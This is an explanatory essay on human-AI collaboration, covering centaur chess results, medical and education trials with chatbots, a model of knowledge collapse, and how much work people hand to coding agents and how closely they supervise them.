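In 2005 the chess website Playchess hosted a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could use any help, including other people. A team called ZackS won the $10,000 first prize. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers, though many spectators had suspected a top grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov. The pair's chess ratings were about 1,000 points below those of some grandmasters in the event. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and the help of a strong colleague. Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer, had been eliminated before the final.

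Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reprints the lesson Kasparov drew from this: "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He added that this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

The winners described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually chose up to three promising moves, based on experience or on agreement among their chess engines (programs that evaluate positions and suggest moves). Each man then explored different lines, and they compared the best ones across engines. They knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain positions, and they knew about the horizon effect, in which an engine stops calculating just before something important happens.

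They won one game of the final and drew the other three. In the win, they used an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games against engines. On move 23 they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first and moved their queen instead, because this forced Dobrov to move his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. So the two amateurs improved on their machines, though one tournament can't show how often such a team would win. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reported that a team running Hydra's hardware won the next event.

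### When the advantage disappeared

The organisers held eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances from them with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. He used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to grade the moves. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. This suggests that people helped, though not on every measure.

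The actual results were also mixed. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first of 112 participants in the stage before the final, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Human-led teams then dominated the final, according to Arno Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

The clearest figures come from a 2014 tournament that Nickel directed. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) lists 96 games between centaurs and engines playing alone in the first 18 rounds. The centaurs won 24, lost 13 and drew 59, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5. They had White, and so the first move, in 54 of the games. They scored about 65% with White and about 44% with Black, so they would have scored about 54% if they had played each colour equally often.

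Even this small advantage depended on the opponent. Thirty of the games were against a private engine on powerful hardware, and those ended level, with four wins each. Against the other engines, the centaurs scored 58%. Nickel thought their advantage came mainly from the opening, where a person could steer the game towards positions that suited their preparation. But people made mistakes entering moves and lost time operating the software. One player missed a winning attack because he trusted several engines that rated the position as drawn, although his opponent had seen the attack on another engine.

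By 2017 human players no longer gave centaurs a visible advantage over engines alone. That spring an engine called Zor finished first in a $20,000 freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third. Tables by a participant in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a discussion between Ozymandias and Steamhammer, show Zor with 11.5 points from 20 games and several centaurs with 11. About 89% of the games were draws. Half a point doesn't show that the engine was better, especially as Zor had faced some weak opponents.

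The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) that a person's main job in a human-computer team had often been to decide which engine to trust when the engines recommended different moves. For years the engines were so strong that choosing between them was pointless. The choice later became useful again because engines now work in different ways, but by then a program was making it.

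Amodei's dates need some adjustment. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he said in February 2026 that 15 to 20 years earlier, a person checking an AI's moves could beat a person or an AI alone. Centaurs did have an advantage in that period, roughly 2006 to 2011, but they still had a small one in 2014, 12 years before he spoke. The phase lasted nine to twelve years if it began with the 2005 tournament, and up to 19 if it began in León. The history of chess therefore doesn't support Amodei's expectation of a "very brief" centaur phase in software, though he may have other reasons for it.

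### The skill of working with an engine

In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) examined what made some centaurs better than others, using 112 players who competed both with and without engines between 2000 and 2017. In ordinary chess, a player whose rating was 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win a game. In centaur games, the player's rating made almost no difference.

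Some players were still consistently better centaurs than others, but this skill was unrelated or even negatively related to ordinary chess ability. Nelson Hernandez, a member of the team that won in 2014, told Optum that good hardware and software mattered more than chess knowledge. He said his team had beaten two grandmasters although its members were not ranked players.

When machines overtook grandmasters, one human skill became much less valuable, but another was in demand for some years. The tool view predicts the same kind of change for office work. In chess, though, the new skill also lost most of its value. In Krakowski and colleagues' data, draws made up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of games between engines, so a skilled operator had less and less influence on the result.

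The freestyle results show only that people stopped improving the machine's play during the game. Their preparation may still have mattered, because even for an "engine alone", a person chose the program, tuned it and bought the hardware.

### Three years without a win

Perhaps centaurs didn't have enough time to improve on their engines. Correspondence chess is a good test of this, because its players have days to think about a move and its world championship allows engines. If people could do better than an engine by thinking longer, they should be able to do so there.

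Before engines were strong, correspondence chess games often had a winner. Jon Edwards, the 32nd world correspondence champion, notes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. The 28th champion, Leonardo Ljubicic, won four games and drew the other twelve. The Washington Times reported in 2016 that he said nobody could still achieve a significant result without engines and databases. In the 32nd final, 119 of 136 games were draws, and the chess blog Tartajubow (2025) attributes a few of the others to human error.

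The 33rd final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. It had 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins happened because one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, died during the event. Ten players shared the title, according to Gian-Maria Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025).

Edwards had thought a person could still contribute. He told readers of American Chess Magazine (2023) that with White he chose openings that fixed the pawns in place and left room for long manoeuvres, even if the engine rated the position exactly equal. He also warned against playing a favourite opening out of habit. He loved the Kan Sicilian defence but thought using it in correspondence chess risked a loss.

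These finals show that more thinking time didn't bring back the human advantage. They can't show directly that an engine alone would do as well, because no engine plays in them without a person. Chess may also be a draw if neither side makes a mistake, in which case even a brilliant partner can't improve on an engine that never errs.

### When an override helps

A person can be much weaker than a machine and still improve its play, as Cramton and Stephen did. The team plays exactly as well as the machine unless the person overrides its move, and overriding helps only if the person is right more often than the machine in those cases.

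Suppose a machine has to find the best move in 1,000 positions and succeeds in 900. Its human partner overrides it in 50 positions. In those 50, the person is right 25 times, the machine would have been right 15 times, and both are wrong 10 times. The team gains 25 correct moves and loses 15, so it finishes with 910.

Now the same person faces the same positions with a stronger machine, which finds the best move in 980 of them. It gets 22 of the 25 moves that the person used to correct right, so the two now agree on those. It also solves eight of the ten positions that neither had solved before, but the person still prefers the wrong move there. They now disagree on 28 positions, and the person is right in only three.

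| Out of 1,000 positions | Older machine | Stronger machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone finds the best move | 900 | 980 |
| Person overrides the machine | 50 | 28 |
| Person right, machine wrong | 25 | 3 |
| Machine right, person wrong | 15 | 23 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 2 |
| Team finds the best move | 910 | 960 |

The person is as good at chess as before and would still pick the best move in the same 25 of the original 50 positions. The machine now finds most of those moves too, and when the two still disagree, the person is usually wrong. The team is much better than it was, but it would be better still if the person never overruled the machine.

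The person could avoid this by overriding the machine only in the three positions where they are right and it is wrong, but they would have to know which three. Their confidence is a poor guide because they were also confident in the other 25. A person who can't tell these positions apart does best by always accepting the machine's choice, in which case they add nothing to the team's result.

The example treats all mistakes as equally serious. In real work, one override that prevents a disaster may outweigh twenty that each waste a few minutes. This is a good reason to keep a person on a task with rare but very serious errors, if the person can recognise those errors. People may not always be able to do so. Casner's pilots noticed that something was wrong but often didn't work out what.

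### Other experts and their machines

The same thing happens outside games. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by a fairly small gap of 0.23 standard deviations.

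The average hides a difference we would expect from the arithmetic. Adding the AI improved people's results where they were better than it, but adding a person made the AI's results worse where the AI was better. The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the better partner at decisions, such as classifying an image or making a diagnosis, and slightly better at creating something, such as a text. However, only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance.

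A plausible reason for the difference is that in a decision somebody has to choose between two answers, whereas a writer can keep a good paragraph from the AI and rewrite a bad one. The experiments all appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and most tested systems far weaker than today's, so the averages are now mainly of historical interest. The finding that the result depends on which partner is stronger should hold for longer.

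Trials with doctors have tested more capable models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written descriptions of difficult cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then one of the best language models. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

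The doctors therefore gained almost nothing from using an AI that was better at diagnosis than they were. They may have asked it narrow questions, as if it were a search engine, or ignored answers that contradicted their own. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between AI and people using AI assumes that people can make good use of the AI's abilities.

Two trials from 2025 were more encouraging. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and further care, which often have no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 did better than those without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians and an AI diagnose cases independently, after which the AI wrote a comparison of the two opinions. Clinicians who worked this way scored 82%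 when they went first and 85% when the AI did, compared with 75% for those using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the teams could have been due to chance.

A better process clearly helped the doctors, as Kasparov would have expected, but it only brought their scores closer to the AI's. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of the three trials, and the models have improved a great deal since.

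In these written cases, however, another doctor had already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to include. A real patient may forget to mention a symptom or be too embarrassed to. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) found that language models given the full description of a medical scenario identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Members of the public who had to describe the same scenarios to the models in conversation identified one in fewer than 35%. Many left out important details or didn't follow the advice. A doctor who knows what to ask could add a lot without ever overriding a diagnosis. Hospitals also need doctors for much more than diagnosis, as the growing number of radiologists shows.

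### Is chess a special case?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception because it rewards very fast calculation. They say that when a real task needs such speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part with a narrow system while people control the rest.

They are right that calculation is unusually important in chess. A person can't examine billions of positions even with unlimited time, so the correspondence results are compatible with their argument. The medical trials are harder to explain this way. A diagnosis doesn't depend on reacting within a second, and the doctors had time to think, yet GPT-4 still did better. Its advantage probably came from broad knowledge and considering more possibilities.

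Other differences between chess and most work support their conclusion better. Both players can see the whole position, the rules never change, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A program can play millions of practice games against itself without harming anyone. A doctor has to find out things that aren't in the file and may have to ask whether the patient would rather live longer or avoid a painful treatment. In such work, a person can help by supplying information or clarifying the goal, even if the machine reasons better.

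The chess precedent applies best to the parts of a job where all the information is already on the screen and somebody can later check the answer. In those parts, people should expect to stop improving the result once the machine is good enough. These parts make up more of some jobs than others, and their share will grow if machines also learn to ask the right questions.

### What the players kept

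People kept playing chess after machines became better at it. In 2026 the Indian grandmaster Vaishali Rameshbabu won the Women's Candidates Tournament in Cyprus, which gave her a match for the world title. She told the international chess federation that it was a dream come true for her family (FIDE, *Vaishali Rameshbabu*, 2026).

Engines have changed the human game, though. Players prepare their openings so thoroughly with them that one world championship match had 12 draws in a row before faster games decided it. Former world champion Magnus Carlsen has since moved towards quicker games and a version of chess that randomises the starting position, which makes memorised openings nearly useless, according to TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. (Confusingly, this version is also called freestyle chess, but it bans computer help.)

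Machines have also helped people learn to play better. Irene Tracey compared human thinkers with runners, whom people still admire although cars are faster. Kasparov had rejected this comparison in 2010, because a car doesn't help anyone run faster, while a chess computer does help people play better chess. A child in a country with few coaches can now practise at home against a world-class chess program. In 1958 Bobby Fischer became the youngest grandmaster ever, at 15, a record that stood until 1991. By 2010, twenty others had become grandmasters at a younger age.

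*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) provides better evidence. It uses the gradual spread of early chess computers to compare players who had access to one with players who didn't yet. The computers improved people's results by substituting for human training partners, who were hard to find. But they didn't make typically human mistakes, so the people who trained with them didn't learn to exploit such mistakes.

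Something similar happened in Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to compare more than 5.8 million moves, played by professionals between 1950 and 2021, with the alternatives to each. After programs overtook people, the professionals' moves became significantly better. They also played more moves that nobody had tried in that position before, and these were better than earlier new moves.

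Players may have copied some of those new moves from a program they had studied at home. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi and colleagues analysed about 750,000 professional moves from the years around the release of a strong public Go program. The players improved most in the opening and chose the program's preferred move more often. Openings are the easiest part to memorise, so this looks partly like copying. But the players also made fewer and smaller errors in tournament games, where they had to play without the program. In the terms used for maps and satellite navigation, their competence rose as well as their capability.

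Both groups worked with capable software, but Go professionals improved, while Polish doctors may have got worse at finding growths without AI. The players used the software before and after their games to learn why a move was good or bad, and tournament rules made them play without it. The doctors used it during examinations, and nothing required them to find out how well they did without it until the researchers compared their results.

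## Students and new programmers: learning with a tool that can do the work

The Go professionals who improved by studying with software already played at a high level. A pupil who asks a chatbot to add two fractions may never have learned how, and the chatbot gives the answer just when the pupil would otherwise have practised.

### Calculators in the classroom

Calculators usually helped pupils in the two meta-analyses that Margondai and colleagues cite, but the benefit depended on the pupils' age and the kind of test. In the first, *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986), Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was American fourth graders, aged nine or ten, whose basic skills seemed to weaken with sustained calculator use. Pupils of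 that age are usually learning long multiplication and division, so calculators may have replaced practice they still needed.

The second, by Aimee Ellington in 2003, separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that didn't. Pupils' skills improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests, which is a clear gain in capability. When the test excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but the calculators did no harm, so competence at least held up.

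A calculator does only part of the work in a word problem. Pupils still have to work out, for example, that they need to divide 84 by 7. A chatbot accepts the whole problem as printed in the textbook, and a pupil can use it at home without an accompanying lesson.

### Better practice, worse exam

In the autumn of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared three ways of practising mathematics at a large Turkish high school before an exam that pupils took without AI (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Nearly 1,000 pupils took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot that used GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input to guide pupils with hints instead of giving them the answer, according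 to Knowledge at Wharton.

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with textbook group | Exam score without AI, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor chatbot | 127% higher | About the same |

Bastani's team found that pupils used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". The safeguards in the tutor version removed most of the harm. This comparison is the most useful part of the experiment because both chatbots used the same model and the researchers decided which pupils got each one.

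But they didn't produce any extra learning. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems correctly as the textbook group, but did no better in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots were a great success.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

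Professionals also have to keep learning. Programmers, for example, regularly have to learn new libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood Trio's concepts, could read code that used Trio and could find mistakes.

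The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without AI about 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The gap was widest on questions about finding mistakes. People without AI ran into a median of three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group. They had to fix these errors on their own, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

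The AI group also gained little in return. They finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
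|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

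The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, as much as the group without AI. Two of them had let the assistant write the code first, so generating code doesn't rule out learning from it. But people chose their own way of working, and the ones who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. Each row's average is also unreliable because it covers only two to seven people.

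The researchers had trouble stopping participants from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway.

### Two larger trials that disagree

Larger trials followed in 2026. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three experiments with GPT-5. The first, on fractions, excluded people who did badly during practice, so weaker participants could stay in the AI group if the chatbot had answered for them. The second fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fraction questions beforehand.

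In that second experiment, one group then solved 11 harder problems with access to GPT-5, while the other group worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The AI group solved 71% of them and the control group 77%. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the control group 89%. The AI group also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% in the control group.

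These sessions lasted about fifteen minutes, too short a time for anyone to forget how to add fractions. The people without AI had just practised on similar problems, which probably explains some of the gap. Some of the AI users also seem to have become less willing to try, perhaps because working alone felt slow after instant answers. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers, so they lost no money by giving up. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether the effect lasts a day, let alone a school year.

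By contrast, a trial at Middlebury College in Vermont found that students learned more with access to AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Half could use AI, and most of them chose GPT-4o. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students without access averaged 56%, and access to AI raised scores by 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 standard deviations. A week later, the advantage was still 5.1 points, and the students who had been given access also wrote clearer and more relevant essays without AI.

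This result is surprisingly different from that of the programming experiment, since both studies used GPT-4o, an unfamiliar topic, a 35-minute limit and an immediate test without AI. But the Middlebury test covered facts and concepts, while the programmers had to find mistakes in code. On average, the Middlebury students with access to AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching than the others, so they may have given up the part of the work that taught them least about gene editing. The programmers who handed over the coding gave up their only practice at finding mistakes.

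The incentives differed too. The Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct test answers, while the programmers received a flat fee and had to work fast. Either difference could explain the results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between tasks that involve acquiring knowledge and those that involve solving problems, which counts somewhat against the difference in tasks as the explanation.

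Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments. On average, AI improved learning by 0.18 standard deviations, but the estimates varied widely. The loss in the Turkish exam, 0.19 standard deviations, was about as large as the average gain. Many of the trials that found benefits used AI as a coach or put a teacher in charge, so the average is weak evidence of how much a pupil would learn alone with an ordinary chatbot.

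Most of these experiments used models that are now old. The Turkish pupils used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 also have newer successors. The higher-education meta-analysis found similar effects for ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, perhaps because the lessons rarely needed the stronger model. Coding agents may be a bigger change, because they can now complete a task without the user writing a series of questions. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, since participants in their study at least had to think about what to ask.

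### Does it help to learn first?

Krakauer's model predicts that people who learn a skill before they get the tool will keep it, while those who get the tool first may never learn the skill. People often cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, as evidence for this. In the study's first three sessions, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no aid while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and most couldn't quote from the essay they had just written.

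The fourth session bears on the order of learning. Eighteen people came back and swapped conditions, so the nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and the nine who had written without any aid now used it. Everyone wrote again on a topic from an earlier session. Seven of the nine former ChatGPT users couldn't quote from their new essay, compared with one of the nine who had started without aid. The former ChatGPT users also showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written unaided from the start.

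This fits Krakauer's prediction, but the design can't separate the effect of order from other effects. The people who started without ChatGPT had already written about the topic themselves, so they had more to remember when they returned to it. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided in the laboratory for the first time, while the people who had always written unaided had three sessions of practice. To test the order of learning, both groups would need equal time with and without ChatGPT, followed by the same unaided essay.

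The groups were also very small, with nine people each. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, describe the study as weak evidence and note that neuroscientists disagree about whether lower connectivity means worse thinking. A brain may be less active because the task is easier.

### What surveys can and can't show

Surveys reach more people than laboratory studies and cover AI use in ordinary life. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of how they used AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found that frequent AI users did worse on measures of critical thinking and handed over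 more of their mental work.

Neither survey shows that AI made anyone think less well. People who dislike difficult thinking may already be more likely to use AI. Lee's survey also relied on participants' descriptions of their own effort. Checking a routine email less carefully can be sensible.

People don't always know what they have learned, either. At Middlebury, students with AI access scored better on the test than the others but rated their knowledge no higher, so a survey would not have shown the improvement. The surveys still show which habits are common enough to be worth testing in an experiment.

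### When the same chatbot teaches

The experiments suggest that a chatbot helps people learn when they still do the part of the work they need to practise, and replaces learning when it does that part for them. For example, a student can use it to learn why a proof works, but a student who asks for the proof and hands it in has skipped the practice.

Seeing the answer seems to be a problem only when it comes before the learner has tried. In the GPT-5 trials, participants in both groups saw the correct solution after making a mistake. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a 2024 experiment with 274 people learning mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help.

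There is reasonably good evidence that the design of the lesson or the software matters. The best comes from experiments that randomly assigned different versions of the help, as in Turkey. Contractor and Reyes cite another experiment in which guided study with AI worked better than unguided access. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review from Microsoft, which itself sells AI to schools, also warns that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking if nobody provides structure.

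The evidence about learners' own habits is much weaker, because the students decided for themselves how to use the AI. In the second GPT-5 trial, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. At Middlebury, students who had the AI draft their text wrote better essays while they had it, but this improvement disappeared a week later. Students who used it to explain things kept their higher test scores.

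In the GPT-5 results, the 37 people who had access to the chatbot but said they didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group solved 77%. Both groups had worked without help, so the chatbot can't have caused the difference. People who ignore an available chatbot are probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the three easy questions at the start didn't show it. People who ask for hints may have the same advantage, so a teacher can't assume that telling everyone to ask for hints would raise the other pupils to 76%.

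### When a whole community learns less

A person who learns less with AI but makes better decisions may benefit overall, even if everyone else ends up worse off. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models mathematically how this could happen.

In the model, a good decision requires both general and specific knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs to know about diseases and about the patient. Knowing the patient's symptoms is worthless without any knowledge of what causes them. By working through a difficult case, the doctor learns something about the patient and also adds a little to what the whole profession knows. The doctor benefits from learning about the patient but gets almost nothing for adding to the profession's knowledge, and so ignores that contribution when deciding how hard to work.

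In the model, AI gives the doctor advice about the specific case. The better this advice is, the less the doctor gains from working the case out, so the doctor makes less effort and adds less to general knowledge. This is a sensible choice for each doctor, but it leaves less general knowledge for the doctors who come after them.

The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next according to this equation:

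K(next) = 1 / [1 / (K + λE) + Σ²]

K (X in the paper) measures how precisely the community knows the general facts, E is everyone's total effort, λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how quickly the world changes. The stock of knowledge shrinks because knowledge goes out of date, for instance when new diseases appear. It includes everything people can look up, so the model isn't about what they remember.

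Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1, Σ² is 0.25, and K and E are both 2. The next K is then 1 / (1/4 + 0.25) = 2, so people are learning just fast enough to keep K steady. If good AI advice leads them to halve their effort, K falls to 1.71 in the next period. It would settle at about 1.56 if effort stayed at half, but people make even less effort because working out a specific case is less rewarding when they have less general knowledge to build on. K therefore falls further.

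Whether this ends in collapse depends on how much people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this by the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge declines as AI improves but settles at a positive level. If it is above 4, a community that starts with too little knowledge loses all of it, and above a certain level of AI accuracy, every community does. An elasticity of 4 is high, since a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third.

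During a collapse, the AI's advice can remain as accurate as before, but it becomes useless because nobody has the general knowledge to combine with it. For this reason, people in the model are usually best off with moderately accurate AI. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, policymakers would generally need a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi object that no company wants to make its product worse, and countries would find it hard to verify that others were keeping to the cap. The paper's other remedy, better ways of sharing what people learn, is more practical. It always helps in the model because each person's effort then benefits more people.

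The assumption most open to doubt is that AI itself adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are now available to every biologist. They also point out that AI can help a programmer turn a quick fix into documentation that others can use. General knowledge grows if AI adds more to it than people stop adding.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this in an extension where AI produces some new general knowledge without people. They find the same basic dynamics as long as AI can't fully replace human effort, but the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge instead of none. The weaker prediction, that people will underinvest in knowledge others could use, therefore holds in both versions of the model, while complete collapse occurs only in the simpler one.

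Some evidence supports the weaker prediction. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public, the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable sites. A programmer who asks a chatbot gets the same problem solved, but the next programmer can't read the answer. Kallel and El Louadi caution that the discussion may have moved to private chats and company wikis, in which case the knowledge still exists but fewer people can use it.

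Nobody has measured the elasticity for any profession. The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik takes the danger seriously but calls the complete disappearance of general knowledge only a theoretical possibility for now. The model also leaves out some of the ways people pass on what they know. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations never overlap, so no experienced person can teach a beginner.

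Institutions can also make people's effort depend less on its immediate reward. Acemoglu and colleagues mention the minimum years of training required for doctors. An exam without AI works similarly, because students have to learn the material however good their chatbot is.

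## Software and AI research: from completing a line to running the project

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had to ask a chat assistant for each piece of code they wanted. Coding agents can now take a whole assignment and work on it for hours. AI companies use these agents to build their next models, so they have unusually detailed records of which programming and research tasks people hand over as the tools improve.

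### From a line to a project

Early assistants suggested the rest of a line while a programmer typed. Chatbots then wrote short pieces of code that people copied into their files. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how agents later began editing whole files, then running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. People still choose the goal, but they now leave most of the method and some of the checking to AI.

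| What the person hands over | Who chooses the goal | Who chooses the method | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of a line | The programmer | The programmer | The programmer, before accepting the line |
| A short piece of code, in a chat | The programmer | The chatbot for that piece, the programmer for the whole program | The programmer, who copies it in and tries it |
| A task, to one agent | The programmer | Mostly the agent | The agent runs tests, then the programmer reviews the change |
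| Hours or days of work, to a team of agents | A person | The agents, including how to divide the work | Often another AI system first, then a person |

According to Anthropic, in March 2024 its model Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. Such estimates come from the testing organisation METR and usually refer to tasks that a model completes half of the time. A company therefore can't assume that the model will succeed at a 12-hour task.

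People do hand over longer tasks than before. In May 2026, more than 70% of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave it a task that would take a person over an hour, according to OpenAI. That month Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase, up from a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, wrote that most people he met at leading laboratories coded entirely through AI, and increasingly used it to write the tests and check the code too. (He is a co-founder of Anthropic, not the philosopher who wrote about extended minds.)

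AI systems are now sometimes assigned whole projects. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model called Luna, working from a fairly vague instruction. Post-training is the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

But agents still fail to finish most long tasks alone. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya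 completan casi la mitad* (2026), so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

### How closely people watch

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action, such as running a command, unless they turned this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions.

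Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to beginners approving each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. Following the same people over time would give better evidence.

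The median length of these turns was about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were also becoming more willing to let the agent work on its own.

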